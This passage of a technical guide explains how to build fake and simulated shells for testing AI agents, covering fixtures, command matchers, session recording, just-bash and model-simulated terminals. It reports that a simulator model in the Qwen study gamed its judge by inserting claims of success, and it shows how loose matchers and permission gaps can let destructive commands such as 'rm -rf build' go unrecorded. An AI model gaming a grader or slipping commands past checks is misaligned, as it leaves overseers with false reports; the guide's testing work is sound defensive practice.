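Some harnesses have to start a program during setup, for example to read the project's version from git. They can run with the additional flag `--allow-child-process` and call `process.permission.drop('child')` before the model's first turn. The harness can't undo the drop, but processes already running stay open, so a shell started during setup would still accept commands. An audit mode, `--permission-audit`, reports forbidden actions but lets them happen, which makes it useful for surveying an unfamiliar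 harness, provided the survey runs in a container.

The Node.js documentation describes the permission system as a seat belt for trusted code, with no guarantee against malicious code. It also lists several gaps. Code can use files that are already open without a further check. If a developer sets the start-up options of a worker thread (a part of the program that runs in parallel), the thread doesn't inherit the permission flags unless the developer lists them again. A restricted process can also make another Node.js process run by the same user open its debugging interface. Anyone who expects hostile code needs a container or a network block as a second barrier.

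Neither check works with substitute programs on the search path, because that method starts a real shell for every command. For the other two methods, the builder should also test the check itself, for example by making the harness start `true`, a program that does nothing and reports success. If the test still passes, the check isn't monitoring the process that runs the harness's commands.

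## Writing, matching and recording fixtures

Once every command reaches the fake, the quality of its responses depends on its fixtures and on the matcher that chooses among them. A loose matcher can return success for a command that has no fixture, while an extra space in a command can end the session if the matcher is strict.

### What a fixture contains

The simplest fixture returns the same result for every command. The tests of Lilith-Shell, a small program that runs shell commands for AI models, patch `subprocess.run` so that it always returns the output "test output", no error text and exit code 0. One test sends `echo test`, for which a real shell would print `test`, but the difference is harmless because the test only checks that the program passes on the command, the directory and the result. Another test raises a timeout error for `sleep 999` to avoid waiting for a real timeout.

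Fixtures for a live model need more detail. They have to specify when they apply and everything that the command would have changed. Here is one in full:

```json
{
  "when": {
    "command": "cat march.csv april.csv > spring.csv",
    "arguments": ["cat", "march.csv", "april.csv"],
    "output_file": "spring.csv",
    "directory": "/home/dev/invoices",
    "environment": {"LANG": "en_US.UTF-8"},
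    "input": ""
  },
  "then": {
    "output": "",
    "error_text": "cat: april.csv: No such file or directory\n",
    "exit_code": 1,
    "file_changes": {"spring.csv": "date,amount\n2026-03-04,120\n"}
  }
}
```

The directory matters because the same command gives different results in different places. In a shell that stays open, `cd` changes the directory for all later commands, so the fake has to track the current directory even if it keeps no other state. The environment should include only variables that affect the result, such as `LANG`, which sets the language of error messages. A fixture that required an identical full environment would rarely match on another machine. The input is text that a program receives directly rather than from a file, such as a script that the model pipes into `python3`.

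This command fails because `april.csv` doesn't exist, but it still adds a file to the directory. The shell creates `spring.csv` before `cat` starts, and `cat` copies the March figures into it before reaching the missing file. If the fixture contained only the error text and the exit code, a later `ls` would omit `spring.csv`, which a real shell would list.

### Four ways to match a command

A matcher can check whether the model's command is identical to the fixture's text, or look for that text anywhere in the command (a substring). It can also split the line into a list of arguments, as a shell does, so that extra spaces make no difference. The most thorough method is to parse the line, using the shell's grammar to separate it into individual commands with their operators and redirections. The table shows what each method does with a fixture for `git status`.

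| The model writes | Exact text | Substring | Argument list | Parsed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git status` | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| `git   status` (extra spaces) | No match | No match | Match | Match |
| `git status --short` | No match | Match, with output in the wrong format | No match | No match |
| `echo "git status"` | No match | Match, wrongly | No match | No match |
| `cd src && git status` | No match | Match, ignoring `cd` | No match | Looks up each command separately |
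| `git status; rm -rf build` | No match | Match, hiding the deletion | No match | Finds `git status` but not `rm` |

Matching commands by their exact text never returns another command's answer, but it fails to find a stored answer more often than any other method. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents that answers tool calls from stored responses, describes such misses as unavoidable because agents vary small details like the form of a city's name. Shell commands vary even more, since `ls -la`, `ls -al` and `ls -l -a` all do the same thing.

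Wildcards make argument lists more flexible. pytest-subprocess is a pytest plugin that fakes the processes a Python program starts. Its guide, pytest-subprocess' *Usage*, describes a wildcard for any number of arguments and a pattern for a single argument, such as a path that changes on every run. The pattern has to match the whole argument, which prevents accidental partial matches. The wildcard is riskier because it can also match a second command on the same line. Python's standard function for splitting a command line, `shlex.split`, treats a semicolon as ordinary text. With a space before the semicolon, `git status ; rm -rf build` becomes a list that starts with `git` and `status`, so an entry for those two words plus any further arguments would match it.

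A parsed matcher separates the two commands correctly, but a command's text doesn't always determine what it would do. `rm -rf "$DIR"` depends on a variable, and `rm *.tmp` depends on which files exist. The fake must either have that information or reject the command.

Some systems accept near matches. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that replays recorded tool results, returns a recorded result if the similarity of the call's arguments meets a threshold of 0.75. Similarity is a poor guide for shell commands. The Python module `difflib`, which the benchmark uses as a fallback, gives `rm -rf ./build` and `rm -rf /build` a similarity of 0.96, although the first deletes a directory inside the project and the second deletes one at the top level of the disk.

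### The substring rule in XcodeBuildMCP

The table executor in *Mock Executors for Testing* joins a command's arguments with spaces, then uses the first key in the table that is a substring of the joined command. The result counts as a success unless the entry specifies otherwise. This is fairly safe in XcodeBuildMCP's tests because the project's own code composes the commands.

Suppose a developer borrows this executor for a general shell tool and adds an entry for `git status` with the output "nothing to commit, working tree clean". The model then writes `git status; rm -rf build`. The command contains `git status`, so the executor returns the prepared output and exit code 0. A real shell in a clean project would have returned the same result, because `rm -rf` prints nothing when it succeeds. The table executor has no `onExecute` option to report the command to the test, so the attempted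 deletion goes unrecorded unless the harness keeps its own log of the model's tool calls.

The order of the keys causes another fault. If `git status` comes before `git status --short` in the table, the second entry is never used, because every command that contains the longer text also contains the shorter one. A model that runs `git status --short` then receives the long format. Sorting the keys from longest to shortest fixes this case but still lets the deletion through.

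Joining the arguments with spaces also loses information. `cat "a b"` prints one file with a space in its name, while `cat a b` prints two files. Their argument lists, `["cat", "a b"]` and `["cat", "a", "b"]`, are different, but both become `cat a b` after joining. A test with this executor therefore cannot detect a tool that splits a path at a space. With `rm`, that mistake would delete the wrong files. The executor should compare the lists item by item instead.

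### Pipes, chains and changing values

Once a parser has split a chain of commands, the fake can usually answer it from a table by looking up, in order, each command that would run and joining the outputs. A command after a semicolon always runs, one after `&&` runs only if the previous exit code was zero, and one after `||` runs only if it was nonzero.

Pipes are harder because each program works on the output of the one before. In `cat app.log | grep ERROR | wc -l`, the `wc -l` command counts the lines that `grep` outputs, so a separate fixture for it would need those lines as input. The author can write one fixture for the whole pipeline, but the model may get the same number with `grep -c ERROR app.log`. If a task involves much searching and counting, writing code that does both takes less work than listing every possible pipeline.

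Some values in command output change on every run. For example, `git commit` prints an identifier for the new commit, which the model may later use in `git show`. Returning a fixed identifier helps, because the model copies it from the fake's output and the later command then matches its fixture. Times only have to agree with one another, so the fake should use one session clock for `date`, file listings and commit dates.

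Random values that come from the harness or the model are harder to handle because they appear in the command itself. VCR.py's *Advanced Features*, part of the guide to a Python library that records and replays web requests, describes storing a seed, the starting value of a random number generator, in the recording so that the program produces the same identifiers during replay. This would work for a harness that generates names for temporary files. A tester can't use a seed to control the names a live model invents, and has to match them with a pattern instead.

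### When a fake needs memory

`git status` should return different output before and after a commit. In pytest-subprocess, each registration covers one call by default, so a tester can register "modified: date.py" first and "working tree clean" second. A third call causes an error unless the tester has set the plugin to keep repeating the last output.

The sequence works if the program under test always makes its calls in the same order. A live model might run `git status` twice before it commits. The second call would then show a clean project while the changes are still uncommitted, and the model might skip the commit. Repeating the sequence from the start can also give wrong results. Temporal, which makes software for long-running workflows, provides a fake model for tests that returns to its first scripted reply after the last one. A fake shell that did this would show the modified file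 again after the commit.

A stateful fake is necessary when the correct output depends on whether the model has issued some other command. A table would need an entry for each possible state. If the model may or may not delete each of three files, `ls` has eight possible outputs, and with ten files it has 1,024, whereas a stateful fake needs only one list of files.

The two methods also combine well. The fake can apply each fixture's `file_changes` to a set of virtual files and use a few lines of code to answer `ls` and `cat` from them, while still returning prepared outputs for slow programs such as builds. The tester has to reset the files between runs so that the second run doesn't start with changes from the first. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) recommends such a reset for any simulated environment that an agent can change.

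### Recording real sessions

People who write fixtures from memory get details wrong, such as the exact wording of an error. A recording avoids this. As described in VCR.py's *Usage*, the library sends a program's web requests to the real server on the first run and saves the responses in a file called a cassette. Later runs read the responses from that file.

For shell commands, the first run should use an isolated real shell with a copy of the project. The executor saves each command with its working directory, output, error text and exit code. It can find file changes by comparing the project before and after each command. The recording will be accurate for that machine on that day, but it becomes outdated as the real tools change.

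The replay then needs a rule for finding the right result. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) matches by position, so the third call to a tool receives the third result recorded for it. The replay raises an error if the agent calls a tool more or fewer times than in the recording, but it doesn't detect calls in a different order if the count for each tool stays the same. This matters for a shell, where every command goes through one tool. With position alone, `rm -rf build` could receive the recorded result of `ls`, so a shell replay should also compare the commands.

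Chawla and Koul also measured how many faults in a tool's own code go unnoticed when the tool is replayed. They took six recorded failures, such as the deletion of a production file, and added a guard to each tool to block the unsafe action. They then tested 192 small changes to the guarded tools. Tests that replayed everything caught none of the changes, because the tools' code never ran. Tests that ran the tools on the recorded arguments caught 51, including every change that let the unsafe action through. The examples were small and the models simulated, but any replay that skips a tool's code will miss faults in it. If a harness filters dangerous commands, the actual filter therefore has to run in front of the replayed shell.

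Recordings can also contain secrets. `env` prints every environment variable, often including passwords, and `git remote -v` may print an access token in a web address. Chawla and Koul remove secrets before they store anything. VCR.py can replace a secret with a placeholder such as `<API_KEY>` in the file and restore the real value when it loads the recording. It finds secrets by plain text search, so it misses any that are encoded or compressed. For example, a model that ran `base64 .env` would print the contents of `.env` in a form that the search would miss.

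Restoring the secret makes sense for a program that needs it to form its requests, but with a live model, doing so would send a real key to the model's provider. A dummy key is better, provided the fake uses the same one in commands and outputs so that later commands still match. It is better still to record in a shell that contains only dummy credentials.

Testers should also be careful with recordings from strangers. VCR.py's *Changelog* lists a security fix in version 8.2.1 for a flaw that let a malicious cassette run arbitrary code when loaded. Plain JSON, as in the fixture above, cannot describe code for the loader to run.

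### Leaving the recorded path

A live model will often issue commands that the recording lacks. Khatchadourian ran agents repeatedly on invented financial tasks and compared the order in which they called their tools. In tasks about repairing faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same order across all three attempts in only 26% of 50 cases, and Claude Opus 4 in 20% of 25 cases. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, kept the same order across all eight attempts in 94% of 50 cases. Qwen ran with the least random setting and the Claude models with their provider's default, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison covers only tool names. In a shell session, every call uses the same tool and only the commands vary, so exact repeats are probably rarer.

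*StableToolBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that use web services, calls the real service when it has no stored answer. VCR.py has a similar mode, `new_episodes`, which records any new request. It also has a `none` mode, which refuses new requests and which its guide recommends for potentially dangerous ones. If a fake executor passed commands without a stored answer to a real shell, it would be running the commands that nobody had foreseen.

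pytest-subprocess refuses by default:

```python
def test_unexpected_command(fp):
    fp.register(["git", "status"], stdout="working tree clean\n", occurrences=2)

    subprocess.run("git status", shell=True)                # prepared answer
    subprocess.run("git status; rm -rf build", shell=True)  # raises an error
```

The second call raises `ProcessNotRegisteredError`, and no process starts. A tester can use `fp.pass_command` to let a specific command run for real. `fp.allow_unregistered(True)` lets every unregistered command run for real, so nobody should use it with a live model outside a container.

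### Three answers to an unmatched command

Stopping the test is the most honest response, because the model never sees an invented result. However, the runs that finish are not a fair sample, because they are the ones in which the model did what the author expected, and testers are often looking for unusual behaviour. Suppose 36 of 100 runs finish and 4 of those contain a deletion, while the other 64 stop before any deletion. The rate among finished runs is 11%, but if no fixtures had been missing, the rate over all 100 could have been anything from 4% to 68%. The tester should report how many runs stopped and read the commands that stopped them, because one of them may be the harmful command the test was meant to find.

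The fake can instead reply "command not found", with exit code 127, as a real shell does when a program is missing. The session continues, and the reply is believable for a program such as `jq`, which many machines lack. But the model may then try to install `jq` or write a replacement in Python, and the tester will see extra steps that the fake caused. The reply is also not believable if `git status` worked earlier and `git stash` now produces "git: command not found", so it is suitable only for programs that appear in none of the fixtures.

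Errors of this kind make a model look less capable than it is. In Kamiński and colleagues' benchmark, a call with no recorded counterpart returns an error, so an agent that finds an entirely new route to the goal fails the task. When people checked one model's results, they judged that 230 of the 461 attempts the automatic scoring had failed should have passed. Missing recordings are only one possible cause of these disagreements, but the scores are best read as lower bounds.

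Empty success, meaning no output and exit code 0, is the easiest reply to write and the most misleading. pytest-subprocess produces it if a tester registers a wildcard for all commands, as the guide does in an example that counts calls to `cp`. The reply looks right for `cp`, `mkdir` and `rm`, which normally print nothing when they succeed. For many other commands, empty output has a specific meaning. From `diff old.txt new.txt`, it means that the files are identical. From `git status --porcelain`, which prints one line for each changed file, it means that there is no uncommitted work. A model might run that check before deleting a directory, receive an empty reply and go ahead. The tester would then record a reckless deletion, although the model had checked first and the fake had given it a false answer.

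Some systems use a language model to answer calls that have no identical stored response. *Firefly* (2026), which produces training data for tool use, replays the stored response if a call is identical to a stored one. If the call is only similar, a language model writes a response based on the closest examples, and if nothing is similar, the agent gets an error. *GroupTravelBench* also uses a model, but saves the invented responses in a separate file so that the main store contains only real ones. Researchers can later repeat the missed calls against the real services. Shell testers can similarly collect unmatched commands, run them in a container and add the results to the fixtures.

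### How many runs finish without a gap

Even a small share of unmatched commands stops many long runs. If each step has a probability *p* of matching a fixture, and the steps are independent, a run of *n* steps finishes without a gap with probability *p*ⁿ. For a run of 20 steps:

- with *p* = 0.95, the probability is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so about 36% of runs finish;
- with *p* = 0.99, it is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so about 82% finish.

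For 90% of such runs to finish, *p* has to be about 0.995, which means one unmatched command in 200. Longer runs are less likely to finish, and with *p* = 0.99 only about 61% of 50-step runs do.

In *Firefly*, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of stored ones. If a fake shell matched commands at that rate and stopped whenever it found no exact match, fewer than 1% of 20-step runs would finish. This helps to explain why benchmarks accept near matches.

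Independence is only an approximation, because gaps tend to cluster. A model may use an unusual program repeatedly in one run and only familiar commands in another. Suppose every step matches in half of the runs, and each step matches with probability 0.9 in the other half. The average match rate is still 0.95, but about 56% of runs finish instead of 36%. If the fake returns an error for a gap and lets the session continue, one gap can also lead to others, as the model tries workarounds that have no fixtures.

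A few dozen trial runs give a better estimate than the formula, because the tester can count how many finish. The runs have to be new ones. If the fixtures came from ten recorded sessions, every command in a replay of those sessions will have a match, however badly the fixtures cover the next session.

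## Simulated shells that compute their answers

If a model's commands vary too much for a table of fixtures, the fake executor has to compute each answer when the command arrives. A simulated shell does this with ordinary program code, and a model-simulated shell uses a language model.

### A pipeline in just-bash

just-bash is a simulated shell for AI agents from Vercel Labs, written in TypeScript (a version of JavaScript). Its developers still call it beta software, and the details below are those of version 2.14.0. Suppose a tester gives it a file `names.txt` with the lines `charlie`, `alice` and `bob`, and the model writes:

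```sh
cat names.txt | sort | head -n 2
```

1. A parser turns the line into a syntax tree, a data structure that represents its grammar. This tree holds one pipeline of three commands, the last with the arguments `-n` and `2`.
2. The interpreter finds `cat` among its built-in commands, each of which is a TypeScript function. It calls the function with the argument `names.txt` and a context that includes the working directory, the environment variables and the virtual files. The function reads the file from memory and returns output, error text and an exit code.
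3. The interpreter calls the function for `sort` with that output as its input and gets the names back in alphabetical order.
4. The function for `head` keeps the first two lines.
5. The harness receives the output `alice` and `bob`, empty error text and exit code 0.

No `cat`, `sort` or `head` process starts. If the model writes `sort names.txt | sed 2q` instead, the output is the same two names, and nobody had to foresee either command. vbash, a shell inspired by just-bash and written in the programming language Rust, uses nearly the same pipeline as its introductory example.

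Pipelines in just-bash don't work exactly as they do in bash. In a bash pipeline that ends in `head`, the programs run at the same time, and the earlier ones stop once `head` has enough lines. A custom command in just-bash receives its whole input as one string, so the command before it must finish first. If the built-in commands work the same way, `while true; do echo y; done | head -n 2` would run in just-bash until the loop reached a limit, although it ends at once in bash.

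### What lasts between calls

just-bash keeps files from one call to the next, but resets variables, functions and the working directory. This suits a harness that starts a new shell for each command, like the `subprocess.run` loop in OpenAI's older guide, but not one that keeps a single bash process open, like Anthropic's sample. If the model runs `cd src` in one call and `ls` in the next, an open shell lists `src`, while just-bash lists the starting directory. The model may then look for files that seem to be missing.

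The harness can preserve the working directory between calls by appending `pwd` to each command, cutting the last line off the output and passing that directory to the next call through the `cwd` option. It has to save the command's exit code before running `pwd`, which would otherwise replace it. It also has to carry variables over in a similar way, through the `env` option.

### Which options touch the real machine

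A developer chooses among four file systems in just-bash and can switch on a network and two programming languages.

| Option | Real files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| `InMemoryFs` (the default) | None | None |
| `OverlayFs` | **Reads** a chosen directory; keeps changes in memory | None |
| `ReadWriteFs` | **Reads and writes** a chosen directory | None |
| `MountableFs` | Whatever the file systems mounted inside it allow | None |
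| `network` | None | **Reaches** permitted addresses |
| `python`, `javascript` | The same files as the shell | Only with `network` |

`ReadWriteFs` can change real files even though the fake shell starts no program. When a model runs `rm notes.txt`, a TypeScript function deletes the real file. A tester can protect real files by using one of the first two options. `MountableFs` can combine them, for example with a read-only copy of a company's documents at one path and an empty in-memory workspace at another.

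The tester can supply a function that produces a file's contents when a command first reads the file. In one example from the documentation, the function downloads a web page, so running `cat` on the file causes a real network request even though the shell's own network access is off.

The defaults of just-bash also depend on how it is started. The command-line version uses an overlay on the current directory, so a model can read every file there, but its changes disappear afterwards. The interactive shell that comes with the source code has full internet access unless the user starts it with `--no-network`.

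`curl`, the usual program for web requests, is available only when the developer sets the `network` option. Otherwise, a model that tries it gets "command not found". The developer uses the option to list permitted addresses, and `curl` can make only the two kinds of request normally used for fetching data unless the developer allows more.

just-bash runs Python and JavaScript in WebAssembly, a format for executing compiled code in a sandbox. This makes it more capable than most fakes, because a script that the model has just written actually runs and gives real results. The JavaScript command is `js-exec`, which has a memory limit of 64 MB and a default time limit of 10 seconds. The list of commands does not include `node`, which a model would normally type.

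Limits also stop runaway scripts. The settings in the documentation's example allow 10,000 commands, 10,000 passes through any loop and function calls nested 100 deep. These limits can also stop a legitimate script. A `while` loop over a 20,000-line file, for example, would fail halfway with a message that no real shell prints. The tester should raise the limit for such a task or count the failure as a shortcoming of the simulated shell.

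### Adding the programs that are missing

just-bash cannot run arbitrary programs. It has `grep`, `sed`, `awk`, `jq`, `tar`, `sqlite3` and several dozen other commands, but no `git`, `npm`, `pip` or compiler. A developer can add a command as a TypeScript function, and that function may simply contain a fixture:

```typescript
const unexpected: string[][] = [];

const pip = defineCommand("pip", async (args) => {
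  if (args.length === 2 && args[0] === "install" && args[1] === "cowsay") {
    return { stdout: "Successfully installed cowsay-6.1\n", stderr: "", exitCode: 0 };
  }
  unexpected.push(args);
  return { stdout: "", stderr: "pip: internal error\n", exitCode: 2 };
});
```

The harness should end the session when `unexpected` is no longer empty. Each fixture covers more commands here than in a table, because custom commands work with pipes and redirections. One prepared reply to `git log` also works for `git log | grep fix | wc -l`, since just-bash runs `grep` and `wc` itself.

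The just-bash plugin `CommandCollectorPlugin` can list the names of the commands in each line. For `git status; rm -rf build`, it would list both `git` and `rm`, and so reveal the deletion that the substring matcher in XcodeBuildMCP's test code missed. Because the plugin reads the syntax tree rather than a log of what ran, it should also report `rm` for `false && rm -rf build`, where the deletion never happens.

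### Where Bashkit and Strands Shell differ

Bashkit is a Rust library with the same basic design, and its version 0.9.0 has 156 commands. According to its *Threat Model*, Bashkit limits storage as well as steps, for example to 10 MB per file and 10,000 files in all. It does not follow symbolic links, so a script that reads a file through a link behaves differently than in a real shell. It also has no background processes, so a model cannot start a web server with `&` and then test it with `curl`.

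Bashkit does more to control what commands reveal about the machine. The developer chooses what `hostname` and `whoami` print, `id` always shows 1000 as the user number, and the shell reports its process number as 1. By default, `date` returns the host's real time, but a tester who needs the same output on every run can fix the clock with the `fixed_epoch` setting.

Strands Shell, from Amazon Web Services' open-source project Strands Agents, sends every file, network and credential operation through one component, the Kernel. According to Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model*, a shell starts with no files, and the developer connects directories to it in either `copy` mode, which takes a snapshot of the directory, or `direct` mode, which works on the live files. The default is `copy` for shells created from a configuration file and `direct` for those created with the Python or Node.js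 constructors. A developer who moves a setup from a configuration file into Python and leaves out the mode would expose the real files to the model's commands.

A snapshot is also better than an overlay for repeatable tests, because later changes to the disk don't affect it. The overlay in just-bash reads from the disk during the session, so a colleague's edit can change the output of `cat` partway through.

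Both just-bash and Strands Shell can add a password or key to a web request without showing it to the model. If the server redirects the request, just-bash checks the new address against its rules and may add the password or key again. Strands Shell never adds it a second time, even for the same host, so a service could reject a redirected request that works in just-bash.

### A language model as the shell

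None of these libraries can imitate a compiler, a mail server or a full disk unless somebody writes the code. A language model can try to imitate anything it has read about. In the simplest version, the harness tells a general-purpose model that it is a Linux terminal, adds the session so far and the new command, and returns whatever the model writes. In symbols:

*ô*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ)

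Here *c* is the prompt, *a*₁ to *a*ₜ are the commands up to the latest one, *o*₁ to *o*ₜ are the texts the terminal has shown so far, and *ô*ₜ₊₁ is the predicted reply. The function *f* has no other inputs, so `names.txt` exists only as a mention in an earlier line.

The formula comes from Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models and trained two models to simulate terminals and six other environments, such as web searches and Android phones. Their terminal prompt has five parts:

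- a description of the task;
- the permitted input, as keystrokes with a waiting time;
- the starting state, for example Ubuntu 22.04.3 with Python 3.10.12 and 41 GB of free disk space;
- example exchanges;
- an optional instruction about what should happen.

In one example, a tester instructs the model to simulate a machine with 2 GB of free space. A large package should download normally and then fail to install with the error "No space left on device". A later `pip cache list` should still show the downloaded file. The tester could set this up in a container, but writing a paragraph of instructions is quicker.

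The simulated shell returns the text a terminal would show, including the prompt and the repeated command, with no separate error text or exit code. Results for OpenAI's shell tool include an outcome as well as the output, so a harness built for that tool would have to extract the output from the terminal text and get the exit code some other way.

How much the model has to invent depends on the command. If the agent wrote a file earlier in the session, `cat` has only one correct output, which the model can copy from the history. If the agent opens a `README.md` that supposedly existed before the session, the model has to make up its contents. After that, a second `cat` must show the same text, `wc -l` must give a matching line count, and any program the file mentions should exist. Process numbers and timestamps are easier because almost any value in the right format will do.

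### How the Qwen team trained its simulators

Zuo and colleagues collected more than ten million recorded sessions across the seven environments. The terminal sessions came from agents working in the team's own containers, from public recordings and from earlier model development. A session of twelve commands yields twelve exercises. In each exercise, the model receives the session up to and including one command and must produce the real terminal's output. For the later stages of training, the team used only one exercise per session, because exercises with a shared beginning made the last stage collapse.

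Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the recorded outputs word by word. The team left out most replies that only echo the request, since they teach little.
2. It learned to reason before answering, from 1,580 terminal examples. A general-purpose model had produced three attempts at each, and a judge model had kept the best if it was good enough.
3. In reinforcement learning on 34,125 terminal sessions, the model wrote predictions and received scores for them. A judge model's opinion made up 90% of the score, and small programs that checked for exact facts made up the rest.

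During the last stage, the model learned to get better scores from the judge without simulating any better, by inserting remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its outputs. The team reduced this with the exact checks and by having the judge match fixed content word for word. Anyone who trains a simulator with a model as the judge should look for such remarks, because an agent that reads them will assume its command worked.

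### Comparing predictions with recorded output

To test the simulators, Zuo and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,170 exercises, about 350 of them from terminals. Anthropic's Claude models had worked on Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks for terminal agents, and the team had saved the real outputs. A judge model, GPT-5.2, saw each prediction beside the real output and gave one to five points on each of five criteria:

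- *Format* covers the layout, the prompt and the line breaks.
- *Factuality* asks whether the stated facts are right.
- *Consistency* asks whether the output agrees with everything earlier in the session.
- *Realism* asks whether the command behaves as it does on a real machine.
- *Quality* asks whether the output is complete and no longer than it should be.

The judge required a literal match only for anything that the session determines, such as the contents of a file the agent had written. For files and software that existed before the session, a plausible invention was enough. A good score therefore means only that some machine like the one described could have produced the output, which may differ from what the real machine would have printed.

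The larger Qwen simulator scored 57.7 out of 100 for terminals. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training as a simulator, scored 59.2, and GPT-5.4 scored 53.7. Training raised the larger model's score by only 2.4 points from its starting version, but raised the smaller one's by 7.8, to 54.0. A builder who can afford a strong general model can therefore do about as well with a prompt alone, and special training helps mainly when the simulator must be small and cheap. The ranking is more informative than the absolute scores, because the three judges the team tried agreed closely on the order of the models, but some consistently gave higher scores than others.

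A second set of tests is more informative for someone building a fake shell, because programs checked specific facts in the outputs. The team chose commands whose correct result was clear and tested three abilities:

| Terminal tests passed | Larger Qwen simulator | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction about what should happen | 59.0% | 68.7% | 62.0% |
| Reporting an error when the command should fail | 77.7% | 81.0% | 88.7% |
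| Keeping track of earlier changes | 51.2% | 56.1% | 53.7% |

The best model tested handled little more than half of the cases that depended on an earlier change. These were selected, difficult cases, and most commands in an ordinary session are easier. But if each session contains five such cases and the model has an independent 56% chance of getting each one right, it will get all five right in only about 6% of sessions.

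A simulator also needs to reproduce errors accurately. One that reports success when `mkdir` should fail would hide the kind of fault that led to the loss of Anuraag Gupta's files.

The simulators' best outputs are still impressive. In one session, the larger Qwen model had to predict the result of `curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`. It inferred that Node.js was missing, so the server had never started, `curl` would return nothing, and Python would fail on the empty input. It then predicted the right kind of error message. In just-bash, `curl` would fail for an unrelated reason unless the tester had set up a network.

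### Training agents in simulated environments

Zuo and colleagues also let agents practise in simulated environments and then tested them on established benchmarks. They trained a smaller Qwen model on 4,000 simulated tasks, generated in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform for automating work such as coding, email and file management. After training, the agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of such tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the first score rose by only 1.3 points and the second did not rise.

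Simulation helped agents that use office and developer tools only when the simulator had detailed instructions about each task's hidden state and which errors to introduce. On the Tool Decathlon benchmark, the score rose from 32.4 to 36.1 with these instructions and fell to 31.5 without them.

In web research, an agent trained on invented search results scored 50.3, against 45.6 for one trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine. The simulator was designed to leave the full answer out of its result summaries, so the agent learned to open more pages, about 4 per task instead of 2.5, while the agent trained with live search dropped to 1.5. Opening more pages happened to help on the benchmark, but the example shows how readily an agent adapts to the quirks of its simulator.

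None of these experiments trained an agent in a simulated terminal and then tested it in a real one. The team reports a rise from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but that model had learned to predict the outputs of terminals and other environments and had not practised giving commands to a simulator. The OpenClaw result is the closest evidence for shells, because its tasks include coding and file management.

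### Checking a call before answering it

A simulator that writes its reply in one go has to decide whether a command is valid and what it would print, both at once. Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTools*, separate the two decisions. SynthTools simulates business tools such as a flight booking service, which an agent calls by name with parameters. Each call goes through two steps:

1. Ordinary code checks the tool's name, the required parameters and their types. A language model then checks rules that need some understanding, for example that the start date comes before the end date, or that the customer is in the prepared data. If anything is wrong, the agent receives an error and the process stops there.
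2. For a valid call, the model writes the reply. If the prepared data already determines the answer, such as whether a flight has free seats, the model has to derive the reply from it. Otherwise it invents a realistic one.

The researchers checked 200 replies by hand and found that 94% were correct. Of 498 replies whose correct content was already in the prepared data, 98% were correct. The researchers also imitated 20 tools that an existing benchmark runs as real code, and 151 of 161 replies matched.

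In a much larger test with a language model as judge, 86% of the replies passed. The pass rate was 96% for calls with missing or mistyped parameters, which ordinary code can catch, 84% for calls where the simulating model had to apply a rule, and 83% for valid calls where it had to write a reply. This is good evidence for leaving as much as possible to code.

In 58% of the mistakes, the simulator reported an error for a valid call, and in 10% it accepted an invalid one. Castellani and colleagues welcome this imbalance because their system detects false errors and tries again, whereas a false success would end up in the training data. False errors are more of a problem when testing an agent's behaviour. An agent that wrongly receives "No such file or directory" may recreate the file or search the whole disk, and the tester will blame the agent.

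Their method would be easy to apply to a shell. Code can parse the command and check that the program is on the list of installed software and that the named files exist, so the model only has to write the output of commands that pass.

### One task in both kinds of shell

Suppose a tester has enabled Python in just-bash but has not added a `pip` command. An agent creates a file, counts its lines, and then tries to install a package and load it.

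| Command | Real shell | just-bash | Model-simulated shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `printf 'alice\nbob\ncharlie' > names.txt` | Creates the file | Creates a virtual file | Prints nothing, and no file exists |
| `wc -l names.txt` | `2 names.txt` | `2 names.txt` | `2 names.txt` or `3 names.txt` |
| `pip install cowsay` | Downloads and installs the package | "command not found" | A convincing report of a download |
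| `python3 -c "import cowsay"` | Succeeds silently | An error: no such module | Probably succeeds silently |

The correct line count is two, because `wc -l` counts line breaks and there is none after `charlie`. just-bash gets this right by counting them. A language model can easily answer three because there are three names, though a model that reasons at length may avoid the mistake. Zuo and colleagues describe a case in which their simulator had to give the size of a file it had last shown several commands earlier. It went through the text character by character, including the line breaks, and arrived at the correct 53 bytes. This is a single selected example, and the simulator used a great deal of reasoning for a task that takes one line of code.

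just-bash breaks at the installation, and it does so openly. The tester can see that the fake lacks `pip` and add it. The `pip` fixture shown earlier would only move the problem, though, because the installation would then report success and the next command would still fail. The tester would also have to put a working package where Python looks for it.

The installation looks right in the model-simulated shell, but the result is unreliable because the model cannot consult the package index. If the agent mistypes the name as `cowsya`, real `pip` would look it up and either report that it found nothing or install whatever a stranger had published under that name. The simulator may report a successful installation of a package that doesn't exist, so the tester would not see how the agent handles the typing error. The tester can put the expected failure into the prompt, but in the tests above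 even the best model followed such instructions only about two times out of three.

A builder can also combine the two shells. Custom commands in just-bash can wait for an outside service, so a custom `pip` could get its output from a language model while just-bash keeps the files and counts the lines. The line count would be right every time, and only the text of the installation report would be fictional. The builder still has to create virtual files for whatever the report lists as installed, or the `import` will fail as before.

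### Repeatability, cost, range and errors

A simulated shell gives the same answers only while its software stays the same. go-bash (2026), a Go version of just-bash, warns that the exact output of some commands may change as its developers bring it closer to real bash, and advises users to pin the version. In a model-simulated shell, small differences between runs grow because each invented detail becomes part of the history for later replies. If a tester compares two agents this way, the agents may soon be working on different imaginary machines. A detailed starting state limits this, and saved replies allow exact replay of commands that have already occurred.

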